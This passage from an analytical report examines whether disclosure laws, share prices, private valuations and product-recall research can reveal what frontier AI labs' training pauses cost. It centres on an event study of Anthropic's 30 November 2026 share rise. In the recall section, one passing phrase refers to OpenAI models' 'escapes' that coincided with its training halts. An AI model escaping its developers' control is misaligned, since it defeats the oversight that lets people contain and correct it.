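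Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A lab that holds a model back doesn't have to publish one, so the law can leave outsiders knowing less about a cautious lab than about one that releases all its models. California officials may learn more, because large developers must regularly send them summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

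Labs must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement but allows only 72 hours. Both laws define these incidents as things that have gone wrong. OpenAI might have had to report an incident that led to one of its halts, depending on what its models had done. Anthropic, which says no incident prompted its delay, would have had nothing to report.

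SB 53 could still help deter fake pauses. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes. A false claim to have stopped training for safety reasons would probably violate that ban. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the hypothetical lab earns in less than ten minutes, so the embarrassment of being caught would have to be the main deterrent.

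The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10²⁵ calculations in training. Any new frontier model would exceed that amount, so officials might know about a planned run before it starts. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission again if it decides to wait.

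## What share prices and private valuations reveal

Investors react to news of a training pause within minutes, months before any lost sales could appear in a lab's accounts. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over its whole future, so it should include forgone revenue, which accounts leave out. If outsiders could isolate the part of a price change that a pause caused, they could estimate the pause's cost without relying on the lab's own figures.

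Outsiders can't work out the cost of a training pause from the 15.9% jump in Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026. The shares had traded for only six days before the jump, they were already swinging by several per cent a day, and other big news about the company came out at the same time.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher first estimates the share's normal return, meaning how much it would have risen or fallen that day without the news, and then subtracts it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return:

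abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the return on a market index. α is the share's average daily return when the index is flat, and β is how far the share usually moves when the index moves by 1%. Researchers estimate α and β from trading before the news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, suggests using the previous 120 trading days.

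The last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily variation, usually measured as the standard deviation of its abnormal returns over the same earlier period. An abnormal return more than about twice that size would occur by chance on roughly one day in twenty.

As an invented example, suppose a company worth $200 billion has an α of 0.05% and a β of 1.2. On the day it announces a delay, the index rises 1% and its shares fall 2%. Its normal return would have been 1.25%, so its abnormal return is −3.25%, a loss of $6.5 billion. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, this one is a bit more than two standard deviations below zero and probably isn't chance.

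The $6.5 billion would be the lost profit minus any gain from a better reputation. That may be more useful than lost sales alone for judging whether a lab is sincere, because even an insincere lab would gladly pause if doing so raised its value.

But investors also learn things from an announcement that are unrelated to the cost of pausing. If they conclude from a pause that the lab's next model must be very powerful, the shares may rise by the value of that model, which the lab would have had even without the pause. An event study can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of what investors learned.

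### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives the same percentages. An earlier EconoTimes story, *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), gives a closing price of $102.32, but EconoTimes posted it at 1:27 p.m. New York time, more than two and a half hours before trading ended, so this was a midday price.

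Six days of trading are far too few to estimate α and β. The simplest assumption is that the share normally moves one for one with the index, which leaves an abnormal return of about 14.4 percentage points (15.86 − 1.45). Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion at the previous close, so the abnormal return amounts to about $177 billion.

The assumption that Anthropic's shares move one-for-one with the index is doubtful. On 23 November AI shares surged because Jensen Huang was returning as Nvidia's chief executive, and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, was up about 5.8%. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares slid that day. But the choice of β matters little for 30 November, because the index moved so little. The abnormal return would be 15.9 points with a β of zero and 11.5 points with a β of three.

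The bigger problem is the share's ordinary variation.

| Date | Closing price | Change from previous close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November (first day) | $97.17 | – |
| 20 November | $88.30 | −9.1% |
| 23 November | about $87.60 | −0.8% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| 25 November | about $82.79 | +1.1% |
| 27 November | about $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |

The first two closing prices come from *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price* (Phillips, 2026). The 24 November close comes from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes, including the 6.5% fall in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026).

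The five returns before 30 November have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the rise that day was only about twice an ordinary move. Five returns are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Allowing for that, a return this far from the average would occur by chance about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.12), which falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The same 14-point abnormal return would be overwhelming evidence that something had happened at a company whose shares usually move by 1% or 2% a day.

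Newly listed shares often swing like this while investors work out what the company is worth. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the fall below the offer price "the real price discovery". There were also few shares to trade. Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion in the offering, less than a tenth of the company, and *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) describes 180-day lock-ups that restrict sales by insiders. On 30 November investors traded 335.5 million shares, equal to 30% of the number sold in the offering. With so few shares available, a burst of enthusiasm can move the price a long way, because most of the people who might sell at the higher price aren't allowed to.

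정 notes that this volume was 2.3 times that of the previous session. But that session was shortened for Thanksgiving, so the comparison exaggerates how unusual the trading was.

### Other news on the same day

Over the weekend before the announcement, people in the industry passed around a rumour that an AI lab, probably Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. On Monday, iTnews' *Anthropic plans announcement around the security of post-quantum encryption* reported that the company was about to publish on a related subject. The papers that came out that evening were much less alarming. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that unreleased Claude models had slightly weakened the mathematics behind two newer standards meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic said there was no real-world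 risk to today's security.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, attributes the rise in the shares to the rumour and doesn't mention the training delay. Cybersecurity share prices give this explanation some support, since Cloudflare rose 11.9% that day and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, and it's hard to see why a six-week delay at Anthropic would add that much to either company's value.

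金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), posted 17 minutes after trading opened, doesn't mention the delay either. It attributes the rise to talk that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected, and to a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that annualised revenue would grow about 10% in the month from $81 billion. That growth would add about $8.1 billion to annualised revenue, more than five times what the invented lab lost from its delay alone. Even a modest revenue surprise could therefore easily outweigh the cost of a six-week delay.

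The timing of the rise doesn't show which news mattered. Amodei's essay was out at least 23 minutes before trading began. The shares opened at $96.63, up 5.2%, and were up 8.9% at 9:47 a.m. and 11.4% by early afternoon. About a third of the day's rise had happened by the first trade, but that trade was also investors' first chance in regular hours to act on the weekend's rumours. The afternoon gains are harder to attribute to the essay, because investors had been able to read it since before the market opened.

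The shares had also started rising before the essay appeared. They gained 10.98% on Friday 27 November, when the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). By the same one-for-one rule, that is an abnormal return of 8.7 percentage points on a day when Anthropic announced no pause. Part of Friday's rise might have been a response to the delay if someone had leaked the essay. Otherwise, part of Monday's rise may have had the same cause as Friday's.

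An event study also assumes that investors did not already know the news. EconoTimes had run a story about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus on 19 November, the first day of trading. If that was the same delay, well-informed investors had already allowed for much of it.

### How small the cost is beside the daily swings

Suppose Anthropic's delay cost as much as the invented lab's, between $1.5 billion and $8.7 billion in sales. That is 0.1% to 0.7% of its $1.23 trillion valuation, or 11 to 65 cents a share. The lost profit, which is what matters to shareholders, would be smaller. By early afternoon on 30 November, the share price had already ranged from $95.70 to $103.75, a spread of more than $8.

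Averaging over many events reduces the noise slowly, by a factor equal to the square root of the number of events. With a standard deviation of 7.8 points, a researcher would need nearly 500 pauses to distinguish an average loss of 0.7% from chance, and more than 16,000 for a loss of 0.1%.

A lasting loss of customers would be easier to see. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), a Reuters story, put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the past 12 months. The invented lab lost $0.3 billion a month in sales for two years after 5% of its customers left. If investors expected Anthropic to lose that much every month permanently, and kept valuing it at 40 times annual sales, they would cut its value by $144 billion.

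That would be a fall of 8% to 12%, depending on which of two market values is used for Anthropic. Reuters gave $1.2 trillion based on the shares already issued and $1.7 trillion including those it may have to issue later, for instance to employees. Even a 12% fall would be only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the early returns. So the rise is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to do Anthropic lasting damage, and almost no evidence about whether the delay cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

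### Why the shares might have risen

Several explanations are compatible with the 30 November rise, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | What should also have happened | What did happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The delay made people trust Anthropic more | A rise soon after the essay | The shares opened 5.2% higher, but after a weekend of other news |
| Anthropic's models looked stronger than investors had thought | A fall once the encryption finding proved modest | The shares rose about 4% the next day |
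| Investors expected regulation that would suit the leading labs | Gains for other leading labs' owners | Alphabet rose 7.4% |
| Buyers thought the shares were cheap | A rise that began before the essay | The shares rose 10.98% in the session before |
| Six weeks was too short to matter | No fall | The shares didn't fall |

정 mentions both trust and bargain buying. The evidence for bargain buying is stronger, because the shares had closed below their $83 offer price on 24 November and were recovering before Amodei published anything. The case for trust rests mainly on the shares rising the same day he published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) warns that this timing doesn't establish causation.

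Investors knew by the next day that no encryption standard had been broken, so that day's gain is evidence against the idea that they were buying because they thought one had been. They may still have been impressed that unreleased Claude models could make discoveries in cryptography at all. The delay itself might have given the same impression, because a company that says its next generation of models needs better security implies that those models will be worth stealing.

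Alphabet's rise is hard to interpret. Google DeepMind might gain from rules that smaller developers would struggle to follow, but it might also gain customers while Anthropic waits. Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic. Its stake was about 14% in early 2025, and at that size it would have gained about $27 billion from Anthropic's $190 billion increase in value. That is a small part of a 7.4% rise in a company worth trillions.

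The last explanation in the table explains why the shares didn't fall, but not why they rose. Together with bargain buying and excitement about Anthropic's models, it may well fully explain the rise. If so, the delay had a real cost, but investors thought it was too small to matter.

Anthropic's managers couldn't have known that the shares would jump. The shares had fallen below the offer price less than a week before the decision, so the managers might reasonably have feared another fall. This makes the decision somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the share price suggests.

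### What private valuations can show

A private lab has no daily share price. Its valuation usually comes from funding rounds, often several months apart, in which investors buy new shares at a negotiated price.

A lot can change between a private company's funding rounds. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by June its valuation was close to $1 trillion. Its dispute with the Department of War broke out in those months, but nobody could work out the lost revenue from a valuation that had more than doubled.

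The headline valuation is also a rough measure. Investors in funding rounds usually get preferred shares, which often entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The headline figure treats all shares as equally valuable. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, valued 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that those valuations averaged 48% more than the companies were worth. A lab could therefore keep its headline valuation after a costly pause by offering new investors better protection.

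The terms of a deal can be more informative than the valuation. When SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, the total could have dropped to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. An investor worried about pauses could write a similar clause, lowering the price if the lab stopped training for more than a month. The difference between the two prices would be the estimate of an investor who has money at stake and access to the lab's budgets of how much a pause would cost. The public would probably learn of the clause only through a leak.

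Employees of private labs can sometimes sell their shares in organised sales at a single price. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. These prices reveal little about how even a crisis affects a company's value. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the company was arranging a sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was in doubt for several days but went ahead a few months after he returned, at a reported valuation of "$80 billion or more", which is too vague to show whether the crisis had cost shareholders anything.

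Secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell to new investors through brokers or online platforms, produce prices more often. A researcher could compare quotes for OpenAI shares before and after each of its 2026 halts. But few shares change hands, labs restrict who may buy them, and a quoted price may be one that no buyer has accepted. Many buyers get only a stake in a fund that holds the shares, so the price they pay includes the fund's fees. These prices might reveal a collapse in confidence, but they are too imprecise to reveal the cost of an 11-day halt.

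#### The shares of OpenAI's partners

Some of OpenAI's partners are listed, so researchers can run event studies on their shares instead. For a few days in 2023 it seemed possible that OpenAI would fall apart, yet shares in Microsoft, its largest partner, moved by about as much as they do in an ordinary busy week. They fell 1.7% on the Friday that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, with the news arriving shortly before the close, and rose about 2% on the Monday, after Microsoft said it would hire him.

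A training halt would have a far smaller effect. Suppose OpenAI is worth $850 billion, Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, and a halt lowers OpenAI's value by 1%. Microsoft owns more than a quarter of OpenAI, so it would lose about $2.3 billion, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's value. The effect on SoftBank would be proportionally larger, because it is a much smaller company and owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. If SoftBank were worth $150 billion, the same halt would cost it about 0.6%. But SoftBank's shares often move by several per cent in a day, so outsiders still couldn't distinguish the effect from ordinary price changes.

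The direction of the effect is unclear too. Microsoft also rents computing to OpenAI and sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. A halt could lower the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI while bringing Microsoft more customers.

The timing of OpenAI's September halt also makes its effect on share prices hard to isolate. The press was reporting it by Sunday, 27 September, so investors in New York could first trade on it on Monday morning, along with the weekend's other news. An event study of the restart would have to use 23 October, when OpenAI announced it, because investors couldn't react before they knew.

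### What researchers have learned from product recalls

A company that recalls a product also accepts a loss for the sake of safety, and researchers have studied for decades how recalls affect share prices. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders of drug companies that recalled products lost roughly 6% on average. For both drug and car recalls, shareholders' losses were much larger than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. Competitors' shares also fell.

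Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same car recalls, corrected problems in the data, and found little evidence that shareholders had lost anything. Researchers pooled dozens of recalls at companies with decades of share prices and still disagreed about whether shareholders lost money, so a single day's price move at a company in its second week of trading is weak evidence.

Later studies suggest that investors respond to how serious the hazard is. Thomsen and McKenzie (2001), in *Market Incentives for Safe Foods*, found that meat and poultry recalls over serious hazards cost shareholders 1.5% to 3%, while less serious ones had no clear effect. A 1.5% fall would be detectable in a study that pools many events, but for Anthropic alone it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's change in value.

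A recall also reveals that the product was dangerous, and most of the shareholders' loss may come from that revelation. In 1982 Johnson & Johnson withdrew about 31 million bottles of the painkiller Tylenol, worth around $100 million, after someone poisoned capsules in shops and seven people died. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, estimated that the damage to the brand cost shareholders $1.24 billion. Treating that figure as the cost of the withdrawal would overstate it by a factor of about twelve. Estimates of what OpenAI's halts cost have the same problem, because investors learned about the halts and the models' escapes at roughly the same time. Anthropic's delay is easier to interpret in this respect, since the company says no incident prompted it.

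Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, found that proactive recalls hurt share prices more than passive ones. They suggest that investors take a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects large losses. Investors don't seem to have drawn that conclusion about Anthropic, perhaps because a pause, unlike a recall, can reflect well on the product by suggesting that the model is powerful.

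The first AI lab to pause may sacrifice more than those that follow, if investors treat pauses as they treat car recalls. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters. The first recall in a cluster brought a share price penalty up to 67% larger than those that followed, so carmakers had good reason to wait for a competitor to issue a recall first. AI labs might also wait for each other. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, investors had twice seen OpenAI stop training and start again. If the recall pattern applies to labs, outsiders should give slightly less credit to those that pause later.

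A recall is still only a partial match for a pause, because the company is fixing something it has already sold. CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco is a closer match, because the company had no new defect to reveal. Its shares fell about 1% on the day.

### What a clean test would need

A researcher would need a longer record of ordinary trading before measuring the effect of a pause from share prices. Anthropic will reach 120 trading days in mid-May 2027, but the 180-day lock-ups should end at about the same time, and the shares may behave differently once insiders can sell.

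The announcement should also come as a surprise, at a known minute, with no other important news around the same time. Comparing prices a few minutes before and after it would then exclude most other influences. For 30 November, trades before the market's official opening might still show whether the price jumped when the essay appeared. If the price had already risen by 5% before then, the essay can't have caused that rise.

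Nolan reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An announcement that changed only the length of the delay would be a better test of its cost, because investors would learn less about other things, such as Amodei's views on regulation. A small cost still wouldn't be detectable. Even if the standard deviation of daily returns had dropped to 3% by then, an abnormal return would have to be about 6% to stand out, or roughly $85 billion at the market value of 30 November.

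Pooling data from several labs would help, but there are few frontier labs, and most are private or belong to much larger companies. Reuters reports that OpenAI may list in 2027, which would add another publicly traded lab. Researchers could also check whether rivals' shares rise when a lab pauses, since customers who leave a lab usually go to a rival. This is difficult with the companies listed today because Alphabet's share price also depends on its other businesses.

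Outsiders would probably learn more from analysts' sales forecasts than from the share price. Moadel counts 17 analysts who rate Anthropic's shares, and such analysts typically forecast revenue for each quarter. If the delayed model would have gone on sale in the spring, the cost should appear as cuts, made after 30 November, to analysts' existing forecasts for the second quarter of 2027. A cut of $1.5 billion would be easy to see in a quarterly forecast, but the researcher would have to ask each analyst how much of it was due to the delay.
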